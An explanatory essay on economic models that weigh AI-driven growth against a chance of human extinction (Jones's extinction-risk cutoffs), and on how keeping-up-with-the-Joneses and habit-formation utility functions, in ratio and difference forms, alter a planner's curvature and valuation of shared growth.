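# Keeping up with the Joneses and habit formation in models that weigh AI growth against extinction

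## How economists weigh faster growth against a chance of extinction

In economics, "keeping up with the Joneses" is the assumption that people judge what they consume partly by what other people consume. Habit formation is the assumption that they judge it by what they consumed before. Both assumptions change how much people benefit when the whole economy grows. If everyone's income doubles, nobody moves ahead of the neighbours, and after some years the new standard of living may feel ordinary.

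Both ideas bear on recent economic models of advanced artificial intelligence. AI might raise economic growth far above anything in the historical record, but it might also cause human extinction. Several economists have asked how large a probability of extinction the extra growth would be worth. In their models, the answer depends mostly on how quickly additional consumption loses its value as everyone gets richer.

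The usual starting point is a calculation by Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford. Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, works through two small models, and *American Economic Review: Insights* published the article as Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a plain-language account from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports his caution that the results neither predict nor prescribe anything. The models are useful because they are small enough for a reader to see which assumption determines the results.

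### Utility, curvature and the value of a year of life

Utility, u(c), measures how well off a person is when they consume c. Marginal utility, u'(c), is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. It falls as consumption rises, so an extra thousand dollars does more for a poor person than for a rich one. The curvature of the utility function measures how fast marginal utility falls.

Most of these models use a utility function with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), in which marginal utility equals c^(−γ), where c is consumption. Doubling a person's consumption then divides their marginal utility by 2 if γ = 1, by 4 if γ = 2 and by 8 if γ = 3, whatever income they start from. γ is called risk aversion because it also determines which gambles a person would accept. With γ = 1, known as logarithmic or log utility, a person would accept an even chance of permanently doubling their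 consumption or losing part of it, as long as the loss was less than half. The largest loss they would risk falls to a third at γ = 2 and about a quarter at γ = 3.

Economists model a society's choice by imagining a planner who adds up everyone's utility, present and future, and picks the policy with the highest expected total. Here the planner considers uniform growth, which raises everyone's consumption by the same proportion. Curvature therefore describes both how an individual feels about gambles with their own consumption while everyone else's stays fixed (individual risk aversion, R) and how fast the gains shrink when everyone's consumption rises together (the planner's curvature, γ). If people make no comparisons, the two are equal, and Jones uses a single γ for both.

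One more ingredient is needed because death is among the possible outcomes. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero and writes the utility of being alive as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

The constant ū makes no difference in most of economics because it cancels in comparisons between two levels of consumption, but it matters when comparing being alive with being dead. When γ is above 1, the term c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) is negative, so without a positive ū every life would be worse than death.

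What pins down ū is the value of a year of life,

v(c) = u(c) / (u'(c) · c).

The numerator is the utility of a year alive. Dividing by marginal utility converts it into units of consumption, and dividing again by c expresses it in years' worth of consumption. Jones starts from a value of a statistical life of about $10 million. For example, if 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to eliminate a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That $10 million comes to $250,000 a year when spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left. American consumption per person was around $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption, or v ≈ 6.

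Newer figures give nearly the same ratio. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in its current update, puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for a base year of 2025. Consumption per person in 2025 was $61,285, according to *Personal consumption expenditures per capita*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. Dividing the value of a statistical life by 40 years of consumption at that level gives a v of about 5.8.

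If today's consumption counts as 1, matching v = 6 requires ū = 6 with log utility, ū = 7 at γ = 2 and ū = 6.5 at γ = 3. All three versions agree about the present. They disagree about what happens to v as people get richer:

- With log utility, v = 6 + log c.
- At γ = 2, v = 7c − 1.
- At γ = 3, v = 6.5c² − 0.5.

With log utility, a person must become 55 times richer before a year of their life is worth ten years' consumption instead of six. At γ = 2, becoming 57% richer is enough. For someone with half the average American's consumption, a year of life is worth v = 5.3 years' consumption under log utility but only 2.5 at γ = 2. Because v is lower for poorer people, Jones expects people in poor countries to be more willing to gamble on AI than people in rich ones.

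### How long to run a dangerous technology

In Jones's simple model, society decides how long to run an advanced AI. Running it for T years raises consumption per person from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), where g is the growth rate that the AI makes possible. Humanity survives those years with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly rate at which extinction arrives. To keep the problem tractable, all the growth and all the danger come at once. If people survive, they consume the higher amount for ever. With N people and a discount rate ρ on future utility, the planner chooses T to maximise

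e^(−δT) · N · u(c₀e^(gT)) / ρ.

Consider the choice to run the AI for one more year. With probability δ it wipes out utility of u(c) per person. The growth it brings adds g · c to each person's consumption, which is worth g · u'(c) · c in utility. The extra year is worth having as long as the gain exceeds the expected loss, that is, as long as g · u'(c) · c is larger than δ · u(c). Rearranged, the planner continues while v(c) is below g/δ and stops when

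v(c) = g/δ.

N and ρ drop out because growth and extinction both affect every person and every future year in the same proportion. The decision then depends on whether the value of life, v, is greater than the ratio of the AI's benefit to its danger. As people get richer, v rises until it exceeds this ratio, and the AI is no longer worth the risk.

Jones sets g at 10% a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years, a choice that is deliberately generous to AI. His later simulations, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), show how generous. Growth reaches roughly 5 to 13% a year by the middle of the century if Moore's Law, the rapid and steady improvement of computer chips, comes to apply everywhere, but stays between 2 and 3% if automation continues along its historical path. There is no comparable basis for estimating the extinction risk, δ. Jones tries 1% and 2%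 a year, and says outright that he made both numbers up.

At δ = 1% the ratio g/δ is 10, so the planner runs the AI until v rises from 6 to 10. With log utility this takes 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold. At a 1% risk of extinction each year, the planner accepts about a 33% chance that humanity ends in that time. At γ = 2 the planner stops after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and an accepted risk of 4%. At γ = 3 the planner stops after 2.4 years, with consumption up 27% and an accepted risk of 2%.

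If the yearly risk δ doubles to 2%, the ratio g/δ falls to 5. This is below today's v of 6, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the curvature. The break-even risk is g/6, or about 1.7% a year.

If the AI were safer, with the yearly extinction risk δ halved to 0.5%, the same rule would have the log planner run it for 140 years, until consumption is more than a million times today's, and accept a 50% chance of extinction along the way. Making each year safer raises the total risk because a log planner always finds more consumption worth some extra risk. At γ = 2, the same halving lengthens the run from 4.5 years to 11 and raises the accepted risk only from 4% to 5%.

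### The largest one-time risk worth taking

The simple model requires a value for δ, the extinction risk, and nobody has one. Jones's second model instead finds the largest risk worth taking. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calls this the Oppenheimer question: if AI raises growth to 10% a year when all goes well, but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone, how large a chance would you take? The answer is the extinction cutoff, δ*. The planner adopts the technology if the true risk is below δ* and refuses it if the risk is above δ*.

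Growth now unfolds over time, and ordinary growth of 2% a year continues if society turns the AI down. People are born at rate b and die at rate m. The weight on utility t years ahead shrinks at the discount rate ρ but grows with the population, so on balance it shrinks at the rate r = ρ − b + m. Jones takes ρ − b to be 1% and m to be 1%, which makes r equal to 2%. With today's consumption again equal to 1, the total discounted utility per person alive today, if consumption grows for ever at rate g, is

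U(g) = ū/r − 1 / [(γ − 1)(r + (γ − 1)g)], for γ above 1.

The planner compares U at 2% growth, which is safe, with (1 − δ) times U at the AI's growth rate. Setting them equal gives the cutoff:

δ* = 1 − U(2%) / U(AI growth rate).

When γ = 2, the term ū/r is 7/0.02, or 350. Ordinary growth subtracts 1/0.04, or 25, from it, leaving 325. Growth of 10% subtracts only 1/0.12, or about 8.3, leaving 341.7. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

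Jones also considers infinite consumption starting tomorrow, because some growth models with AI end in a singularity, where output becomes infinite in finite time. Nothing is then subtracted from the 350, so the cutoff rises only to 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%. The table gives his results for other curvatures and for a case in which AI also halves the death rate.

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
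|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly log) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The reason infinity buys so little is that utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. As c grows, the term c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) shrinks towards zero and utility approaches ū without ever passing it. Economists call such a utility function bounded. At γ = 2 the average American today has a utility of 6 out of a possible 7, so only a seventh of the maximum is missing. Ordinary growth will supply some of that seventh anyway. Jones's formula for the case of infinite consumption is the product of these two considerations:

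δ* = [1 / (1 + (γ − 1)v)] × [1 / (1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r)],

where g₀ is ordinary growth and v is today's value. The first factor is the share of maximum utility that people still lack. The second is the part of this shortfall, in discounted terms, that ordinary growth would leave unfilled. At γ = 2 they are 1/7 and 1/2, and their product is the 7.1% in the table. In his 2025 lecture Jones put the intuition in terms of television sets: people who already live well have little use for a fourth flat screen and would rather have more years in which to enjoy what they own.

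Under log utility, which has no ceiling, the cutoff for a finite growth rate g is (g − g₀)/(g + vr). This is 36% for 10% growth and rises towards 100% as g increases. For infinite consumption, a planner with γ of 1 or less would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to work with γ above 1. That reason is a judgement about which conclusions are tolerable, not independent evidence about how people value consumption.

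Existing evidence does not settle the value of γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies and corrected them for journals' tendency to publish large values. They found a mean of 1 in economics applications and between 2 and 7 in finance. Raising γ from 1 to 2 lowers the cutoff for extinction risk at 10% growth from over a third to a twentieth, and the estimates are compatible with either cutoff. It is also unclear whose risk aversion should count. Jones told SIEPR that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more tolerant of risk than the average person, and so more willing to accept the chance of extinction.

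The acceptable risk also depends on the constant in the utility function, as a second calculation shows. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also give their planner CRRA utility and ask what chance of immediate extinction would be worth taking. For 10% growth and a 1% discount rate, they get about 40% with log utility, close to Jones's result. At curvature 2 they get roughly 0.0006%, thousands of times lower than his 4.9%, mostly because they set the constant differently. Jones chooses ū to match what people pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their published cutoffs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. At curvature 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with 6 in the American data. Even if subsistence were two dollars a day, the ratio for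 the United States would be about 84, and their cutoff would rise only to around 0.3%. Both papers find that higher curvature lowers the acceptable risk, but Jones's cutoff at γ = 2 is better supported because it is based on an observed v.

The effect of patience depends on whether utility has a ceiling. With log utility, which has none, Growiec and Prettner find that cutting the discount rate from 5% to 0.2% raises the acceptable risk for 10% growth from 13% to 68%, because a patient planner gives more weight to the enormous consumption of the far future. At curvature 2, utility has a ceiling and the same cut lowers the acceptable risk. Near the ceiling, more consumption adds little utility, so a patient planner mainly stands to lose the long future. Jones finds the same effect for infinite consumption at γ = 2, where the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when r drops from 2% to 0.55%, and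 goes to zero as r does.

The last column of the table shows that longer life is a large exception. It adds years of utility, so its benefit isn't capped by the limit on how much utility consumption can add in any one year. If AI cuts the mortality rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years, and the cutoff at γ = 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, goes further by counting only people who are already alive. If they have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, launching it raises their life expectancy at any extinction risk below about 97%.

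All these cutoffs are based on a fixed risk, although society could spend money to reduce it or wait until the technology was safer. They also rest on the assumption that a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider the chance of extinction worse, and a planner who agreed would accept less risk than the table shows.

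### Comparisons with other people and with the past

In both of Jones's models, utility depends only on a person's own present consumption. Economists who study comparisons add reference consumption, the level against which people judge their own. Here, C usually denotes the reference when it is what others consume, and X when it is a habit. A person with consumption c has utility u(c, C) or u(c, X), and a rise in the reference leaves them less satisfied with the same c.

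The main varieties differ in whose consumption, and from when, sets the standard against which people judge their own. In keeping up with the Joneses, the standard is what other people consume now. The phrase entered this literature through Galí (1994), in *Keeping Up with the Joneses*, who studied how investors choose portfolios and how markets price assets when people care about others' consumption as well as their own. In catching up with the Joneses, the standard is what others consumed a little earlier. Abel (1990), in *Asset Prices Under Habit Formation and Catching Up with the Joneses*, defined it as the population's average consumption in the previous period. His utility function included catching up, habit formation and ordinary utility as special cases, and he used it to explain why American shares had returned so much more than safe assets. In habit formation in the strict sense,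 the standard is the person's own past consumption, averaged over time, as Naryshkin and Davison (2009) describe in *Utility Function and Optimum Consumption in the models with Habit Formation*.

The reference is also called external if people take it as given, as they must when it is the average of millions of other households. With an internal reference, people consider how their consumption today will affect the standard they apply tomorrow, so they may hold back from a luxury for fear of getting used to it. Usage is loose, and finance papers often say "external habit" for a reference built from other people's past consumption, which is much the same as catching up with the Joneses.

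The degree of positionality, a, is the share of the utility from consuming one more unit that comes from standing higher relative to the reference. If a = 0.4, 40% of the satisfaction from an extra dollar comes from moving ahead of others, and the other 60% would be there even if everyone else received a dollar too. People make no comparisons when a = 0, and when a = 1 they care only about relative standing, so growth shared by all makes nobody better off. In *Do You Enjoy Having More Than Others?*, Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson surveyed a representative sample of Swedes and found that income and cars were highly positional on average, while leisure and car safety might not be positional at all.

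Jones's utility function contains neither C nor X, and its a is zero, so a tenfold rise in consumption is worth the same to a person whether they alone enjoy it or the whole world does, and whether it came this morning or thirty years ago. He can therefore take v = 6 from the prices individuals put on their own safety when everyone else's consumption stays fixed, and use it unchanged for a planner who chooses growth for everyone.

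## Utility from the ratio of own to others' consumption

The most common way to put comparisons into a utility function is to divide a person's consumption by a power of what other people consume. Economists came to this ratio through a puzzle about saving, which James Duesenberry of Harvard set out to explain in his 1949 book *Income, Saving and the Theory of Consumer Behavior*. *James Duesenberry as a practitioner of behavioral economics* (McCormick, 2018) describes the puzzle. Household budget surveys from 1935–36 and 1941–42 showed that families with higher incomes saved a larger share of their income. This suggests that a country should also save a larger share as all its families become richer, but in national figures for 1869 to 1929, collected by the economist Simon Kuznets, the share saved did not rise with income.

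Duesenberry argued that saving depends on a family's place in the income distribution. He made utility depend on a person's consumption divided by a weighted average of everyone else's (Koçkesen, encyclopedia entry *Relative Income Hypothesis*). A poor family keeps seeing goods better than its own and spends more to narrow the gap, which leaves less to save. A rich family sees such goods less often. If all incomes double, the poor family is still at the bottom and still sees better goods, so it has no reason to save a larger share of its income. Duesenberry wrote that the "percentage saved will be independent of the absolute level of income" (quoted in Alvarez-Cuadrado and El-Attar Vilalta, 2012, *Income Inequality and Saving*). He also argued that families whose income drops cut their saving first, to protect the standard of living they are used to. He made this argument to explain why yearly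 data from 1929 onwards showed saving rates falling in recessions and rising in booms.

In the 1950s most economists switched to Milton Friedman's permanent income hypothesis, in which people base their spending on what they expect to earn over a lifetime and save windfalls. Under this hypothesis, high earners in a single-year survey save a lot partly because many of them are having an unusually good year. But Friedman wrote in 1957 that the evidence did not justify a firm rejection of Duesenberry's theory. Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2004) found that saving rates also rise strongly with lifetime income, which windfalls cannot explain. Estimates by Alvarez-Cuadrado and El-Attar Vilalta, who used average income in a household's state as the reference, suggest that comparisons are one cause. When that average is 10% higher, the saving rate of a household near the bottom of the income distribution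 is about a fifth of a percentage point lower, with its own income unchanged.

### From saving to share prices

The ratio returned to prominence in 1990 as an answer to a different puzzle. Over almost a century, American shares had returned 6.18% a year more than riskless bills. Mehra and Prescott showed in 1985 that a standard model with conventional levels of risk aversion could not come close to explaining so large a gap. Abel proposed a new utility function in response, and Campbell, in *Notes on Exotic Utility Functions*, writes out its equations. With R for risk aversion and a for the strength of the comparison, they are

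u = (c/ν)^(1−R) / (1−R),

ν = [(own consumption last period)^D × (average consumption last period)^(1−D)]^a.

When a = 0, ν equals 1 and utility is ordinary CRRA. When a is positive, D = 0 gives catching up with the Joneses and D = 1 gives habit formation. In either case, Abel found parameter values that give an equity premium as large as the historical one.

Galí found that keeping up with the Joneses changes the share of their wealth that investors put into risky assets, how much they adjust that share when the risk premium changes, and the risk premium itself. In *Equity Premia with Benchmark Levels of Consumption*, Abel (2006) combined his own version and Galí's in one utility function. Its reference level can mix current and past average consumption. Abel kept the ratio of consumption to the reference because it yields exact formulas for asset prices. Subtracting the reference instead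 would let risk aversion vary over time, but consumption could then never fall below the reference.

### How comparison changes the planner's curvature

With others' current consumption C as the reference, the utility function is

u = (c/C^a)^(1−R) / (1−R), or u = log c − a log C when R = 1.

Turri (2026), in *Human, All Too Human Growth*, writes the same ratio as c^(1−a) × (c/C)^a. This is a weighted geometric average of a person's consumption, c, and its ratio to others' consumption, c/C, with weight a on c/C. If c rises by 1% and C stays fixed, the average rises by 1%, and a share a of that rise comes from c/C. The exponent a is therefore the degree of positionality, and it is the same at every level of income.

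Suppose first that one person's consumption rises while everyone else's stays fixed. The person's marginal utility is

c^(−R) × C^(−a(1−R)).

C is a constant here, so marginal utility falls with c at the rate R, exactly as it would without comparisons. Now let everyone's consumption rise together. Setting c = C turns the utility function into

u = c^((1−a)(1−R)) / (1−R),

and its derivative is

(1−a) × c^(−[a + (1−a)R]).

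The exponent gives the planner's curvature:

γ = a + (1−a)R.

Subtracting 1 from both sides gives γ − 1 = (1−a)(R − 1). Comparison therefore moves curvature a fraction a of the way from R to 1. With a = 0.5, an R of 3 becomes a γ of 2, and an R of 0.5 becomes a γ of 0.75. Under log utility R is 1, so γ is also 1 however much people compare.

This happens because other people's consumption affects the marginal utility of one's own. When R is above 1, an extra dollar matters more to a person whose neighbours have become richer. If R = 2 and a = 0.5, doubling a person's own consumption divides their marginal utility by 4, but doubling everyone else's multiplies it by 1.41. Together, these changes divide it by 2.83, which is 2 to the power 1.5, so γ = 1.5. When R is below 1, richer neighbours make the extra dollar matter less, so marginal utility falls faster when everyone gets richer than when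 only that person does. With log utility, C drops out of marginal utility, so neighbours' gains still lower a person's utility but don't change what an extra dollar is worth to them.

The same curvature determines the price of risks that hit the whole economy at once. Abel shows that when the reference is others' current consumption, investors price these risks as ordinary investors with risk aversion a + (1−a)R would, which is 3 if R is 5 and a is 0.5. A slump hurts less when the neighbours are in it too, so investors ask for a smaller premium on shares, which worsens the puzzle that Mehra and Prescott identified. Abel's catching-up version avoids this because its reference is last year's consumption, which this year's slump cannot change.

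The formula also implies that we can infer little about a from Duesenberry's saving data. If everyone's consumption doubles in every year, marginal utility falls by the same proportion in every year, so nobody has a reason to save a different share of income, whether a is 0, 0.5 or 1. A constant national saving rate is therefore possible even if people never compare themselves with anyone. Duesenberry's other finding, that rich families save more, does not follow from the formula. In any year, C scales the marginal utility of rich and poor by the same factor, so families with the same R, the same interest rate and the same proportional prospects would save the same share of income.

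### What growth for everyone is worth

Comparison also lowers the level of marginal utility that a planner should use. When c = C, one person's marginal utility from their own consumption is c^(−γ). If everyone's consumption rises together, it is (1−a) × c^(−γ). The factor 1−a applies at every level of income, because a share a of each person's gain disappears when others' consumption rises too. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner (2013), in *Discounting and Relative Consumption*, derive the same relation for a much wider class of utility functions, including those that subtract the reference level from own consumption, although the degree of positionality can then change with income.

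The gap is narrower for larger changes. With R = 2 and a = 0.5 again, u = −√C/c, so if everyone starts with a consumption of 1, everyone's utility starts at −1.

- If one person's consumption doubles and everyone else's stays the same, that person's utility rises to −0.5, a gain of 0.5.
- If everyone's consumption doubles, each person's utility rises to −0.707, a gain of 0.293.
- If everyone else's consumption doubles and one person's stays the same, that person's utility falls to −1.414, a loss of 0.414.

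The shared doubling is worth 59% as much to each person as a doubling they enjoy alone. The figure is 50% for a 1% rise, as the factor 1−a implies, and 76% for a tenfold rise. It is higher for larger rises because the gains from shared growth shrink more slowly, with a curvature of 1.5 instead of 2.

Utility in this example has a ceiling of zero, which it approaches as consumption grows without limit, whether people get rich alone or together. Comparison with others only changes how much growth this takes. A person who gets rich alone halves the distance to the ceiling by doubling their consumption. When everyone gets rich together, halving the distance takes a fourfold rise in consumption at a = 0.5 and a 1,024-fold rise at a = 0.9.

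### When only relative consumption matters

At a = 1, utility depends only on c/C. When everyone consumes the same amount, this ratio is 1 however rich the economy is, so growth cannot raise utility to its ceiling. Each person would still gain from an extra dollar of their own, but uniform growth is worth nothing because the factor 1−a is zero. Duesenberry's utility index, as Koçkesen describes it, has this form.

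Abel reports Galí's observation that, in this limit, asset prices are exactly what they would be if people had log utility and did not compare their consumption with others', whatever the value of R. This is because the formula for γ gives γ = 1, the curvature of log utility, when a = 1. An economist who saw only those prices might conclude that people have ordinary log utility, and in Jones's model a planner with log utility accepts a 36% chance of extinction in return for 10% growth. A planner who knew that people cared only about relative consumption would accept no risk for growth, but might still accept some for longer lives.

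Abel excludes a = 1 from models in which output is a choice. With a = 1, people would be indifferent between any path of consumption and one with twice as much for everyone, so a benevolent planner would have no basis for choosing the size of the economy. The problem does not arise in his study of share prices, where output each period is given. A planner considering AI does have to choose between a larger and a smaller economy. Turri likewise requires a to be below 1.

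### Two effects on a planner's decision

Comparison thus lowers the marginal value of uniform growth and, when R is above 1, makes that value decline more slowly as people get richer. These two effects can favor opposite choices by a planner. The table shows how much utility each person gains when everyone's consumption doubles, and then doubles again, in two societies where R is 2 and the marginal utility of a person's own consumption is 1 today.

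| Everyone's consumption, as a multiple of today's | Gain without comparisons (a = 0) | Gain with comparisons (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 0.500 | 0.293 |
| From 2 to 4 | 0.250 | 0.207 |
| From 4 to 8 | 0.125 | 0.146 |
| From 8 to 16 | 0.063 | 0.104 |

In the society that makes comparisons, doubling consumption from today's level is worth 41% less than in the society that doesn't, while doubling it from 8 to 16 times today's level is worth about 66% more. The two societies value a doubling equally when it starts from about 2.9 times today's consumption. Comparison therefore weakens the case for growth that reaches people at today's standard of living. It can strengthen the case for growth that follows several ordinary doublings, because people that rich would gain little from more consumption in a society without comparisons.

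Which effect matters also depends on what the planner gives up. In a choice between consumption now and consumption later, the factor 1−a multiplies both sides, so it cancels and only curvature matters. For the same reason, as Turri shows, the growth rate in standard growth models is the same whether or not people take into account their effect on the reference. In a choice between growth and survival, the factor does not cancel. If a year of life is worth six years of a person's own consumption, then at a = 0.5 it is worth twelve years of consumption that everyone shares. An economist who estimated γ from saving or share prices and put it into Jones's model, leaving v at 6, would capture the change in curvature but miss the doubling of v.

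## Utility from the difference between own and others' consumption

Comparisons can also enter a utility function by subtraction. In the difference form, people get utility from what they consume above a share a of what others consume:

u = (c − aC)^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u = log(c − aC) when γ = 1.

Ljungqvist and Uhlig use this function in *Tax Policy and Aggregate Demand Management Under Catching Up with the Joneses*, which models workers who care about average consumption. Campbell and Cochrane instead subtract a slowly moving habit, which makes risk aversion change over time.

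Call c − aC a person's surplus. A planner who considers uniform growth sets c = C, so everyone's surplus is (1−a)c and utility becomes

u = (1−a)^(1−γ) × c^(1−γ) / (1−γ).

The first factor is a constant, so it only rescales utility. The planner faces ordinary CRRA utility, with curvature equal to the exponent γ for any value of a.

An individual's risk aversion is higher. If one person's consumption rises by 1% while C stays fixed, their surplus rises by 1/(1−a) per cent, because the surplus is only a fraction 1−a of what they consume. Marginal utility falls by γ per cent for each 1% rise in the surplus. Individual risk aversion, for a person with average consumption, is therefore

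R = γ/(1−a).

At a = 0.5, people are twice as averse to risks they bear alone as the planner is to risks that everyone shares, and at a = 0.9 they are ten times as averse.

### Losing alone and losing together

Suppose everyone consumes $60,000 a year and a = 0.5, so each person's surplus is $30,000. If one person's consumption falls by a tenth, to $54,000, and everyone else's stays the same, that person still subtracts $30,000 and has a surplus of $24,000, a fifth less than before. If everyone's consumption falls by a tenth, each person subtracts only $27,000 and has a surplus of $27,000, a tenth less than before. At a = 0.9, a person who was the only one to lose a tenth of their consumption would lose their whole surplus.

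The same asymmetry appears in larger gambles. Suppose γ = 1 and a = 0.5, so R = 2, and a person is offered an even chance of doubling their consumption or losing part of it. If only their own consumption is at stake, they will risk losing up to a third, exactly as someone with ordinary utility and a curvature of 2 would. If everyone's consumption doubles or falls together, they will risk losing up to half, as under log utility.

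Ljungqvist and Uhlig measure the gap between the planner and an individual by the share of average consumption each would give up to avoid random fluctuations. If the fluctuations have standard deviation s, the planner would give up about γs²/2 to steady everyone's consumption. An individual whose consumption fluctuates independently of other people's would give up about γs²/(2(1−a)). With γ = 1, a = 0.5 and s = 10%, the planner would give up about 0.5% and the individual about 1%.

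They also consider a person whose consumption rises and falls with everyone else's, and who can steady only their own. At a = 0.5, this person would pay nothing to do so. When a is higher, they prefer fluctuating consumption, because with steady consumption they would have less than everyone else in every boom. At a = 0.8, with γ = 1 and fluctuations of 10%, they would accept steady consumption only if it were about 1.5% above the average of their fluctuating consumption.

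The formula R = γ/(1−a) holds only for people with average consumption. For anyone else, individual risk aversion is γc/(c − aC). With γ = 1 and a = 0.5, it is 3 for someone who consumes three quarters of the average and about 1.1 for someone who consumes four times the average. In the ratio form, R is the same for rich and poor. With a = 0.5, a person who consumes half the average has no surplus, and below that level the difference form gives no usable answer. This is a problem for real societies, where many people consume less than half the average, but it hardly matters in a model where everyone is alike.

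In *Choosing to keep up with the Joneses*, Barnett, Bhattacharya and Bunzel (2008) avoid the problem by letting people drop out of the comparison. Those who consume more than the average get extra utility from the gap, and everyone else gets utility only from their own consumption.

### One function that contains both forms

Dupor and Liu proposed a more general utility function in 2003, and Johansson-Stenman and Sterner adapted it to study discount rates. It has one more parameter, σ, which governs how people trade their own consumption against other people's. With a division by 1−a added, which changes only the scale of utility, it is

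u = [(c^(1−σ) − aC^(1−σ)) / (1−a)]^((1−γ)/(1−σ)) / (1−γ).

Setting σ = 0 gives the difference form, and letting σ approach 1 gives the ratio form.

To see what σ means, suppose everyone else's consumption rises by one dollar. To stay as well off, a person needs a × (c/C)^σ dollars more of their own consumption. Someone with average consumption needs a dollars, whatever σ is. Someone who consumes twice the average needs a dollars in the difference form (σ = 0) but 2a dollars in the ratio form (σ = 1).

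When c = C, the expression in square brackets becomes c^(1−σ) and utility becomes c^(1−γ)/(1−γ). The planner's curvature is therefore γ for every value of σ.

For individual risk aversion, write B for the expression in square brackets. Up to a constant, the marginal utility of a person's own consumption is

c^(−σ) × B^((σ−γ)/(1−σ)).

Now raise c by 1% and hold C fixed, starting from c = C. The first factor falls by σ per cent. B rises by (1−σ)/(1−a) per cent, so the second factor falls by (γ−σ)/(1−a) per cent. Adding the two gives

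R = σ + (γ−σ)/(1−a),

which rearranges to

γ = (1−a)R + aσ.

Comparison thus moves curvature a fraction a of the way from R to σ. The difference form moves curvature towards zero, whereas the ratio form in the previous section moves it towards 1. For the same R and a, the planner's curvature differs by a between the two forms. The table shows the results when individual risk aversion is 2.

| Degree of positionality a | Difference form (σ = 0) | Halfway between (σ = 0.5) | Ratio form (σ = 1) |
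|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The difference and ratio forms give different results because other people's consumption affects the marginal utility of one's own by a different amount in each. When everyone else's consumption rises by 1%, a person's marginal utility rises by a(R−σ)%. At R = 2 and a = 0.5, the rise is 1% in the difference form and 0.5% in the ratio form.

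Barnett and colleagues report that Dupor and Liu distinguish jealousy, in which other people's consumption lowers a person's utility, from keeping up with the Joneses, in which it makes the person value their own consumption more relative to leisure. The ratio form with log utility has jealousy without keeping up, while the difference form always has both.

### What the form changes for a planner

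With R = 2 and a = 0.5, a planner who uses the difference form has log utility. With the marginal utility of a person's own consumption today set at 1, as in the previous section's comparison of successive doublings, every doubling of everyone's consumption adds 0.347 to each person's utility. In the ratio form, and in the model without comparisons to others, each doubling adds less than the one before.

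Over four doublings, which make everyone 16 times richer, the gains total 1.39 in the difference form, 0.75 in the ratio form and 0.94 without comparisons. So even with the same a and R, comparison can raise or lower the value of a large amount of shared growth, depending on the form.

The choice between the ratio and difference forms can also determine whether utility has a ceiling, which requires the planner's curvature to be above 1. In the ratio form, this holds for any individual risk aversion R above 1 if a is below 1. In the difference form, R must exceed 1/(1−a), which is 2 at a = 0.5 and 5 at a = 0.8. If measured individual risk aversion is 3, utility has a ceiling in both forms at a = 0.5, but only in the ratio form at a = 0.8.

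A modeller therefore cannot use an estimate of individual risk aversion as the planner's curvature without converting it, which requires knowing both a and the form of comparison. Whether an estimate needs converting depends on which risks produced it. Gambles that a person takes alone reveal R. When the reference is others' current consumption, prices of economy-wide risks reveal γ directly. Abel showed this for the ratio form, and it holds in every version of the general function.

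For some other questions, the form hardly matters. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2013), in *State-Variable Public Goods and Social Comparisons over Time*, study how much a government should spend on long-lasting public goods such as a stable climate. They chose the difference form for technical convenience and state that the ratio form would change the exact policy rules but not the qualitative conclusions. That is plausible for a decision about a small amount of spending today. In either form, a share *a* of the last dollar's benefit comes from relative standing for people with average consumption. The choice of form affects curvature, but curvature matters little for such a small change.

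### Evidence on which form fits

Most of the relevant evidence comes from surveys that ask people to choose between imaginary societies. *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2001) gives an example. In society A, a person earns $2,500 a month and the average is $3,000. In society B, the person earns $2,040 and the average is $2,000. Someone who finds the two equally good has an *a* of 0.5 in the ratio form or 0.46 in the difference form. Both forms fit the answer, so one such choice is not enough to distinguish them.

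A second question, about a person at a different place in the income distribution, could distinguish the ratio form from the difference form. Suppose the same respondent imagines earning $6,000 where the average is $2,000, and the average then rises to $3,000. To be as well off as before, they would need about $1,350 more under the ratio form and $460 more under the difference form. Multiplying every income in the original question by the same number would not distinguish them, because both forms predict that the respondent would still be indifferent.

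Alpizar and colleagues knew of only one direct test of the ratio form against the difference form. In *Measuring Future Grandparents' Preferences for Equality and Relative Standing*, Johansson-Stenman, Carlsson and Daruvala (2002) asked students in Sweden to choose the society in which an imagined grandchild would be most content. The ratio form explained their answers better. This is only weak evidence for the ratio form, because the test was simple and run on students, and the researchers themselves concluded that the question needed more research.

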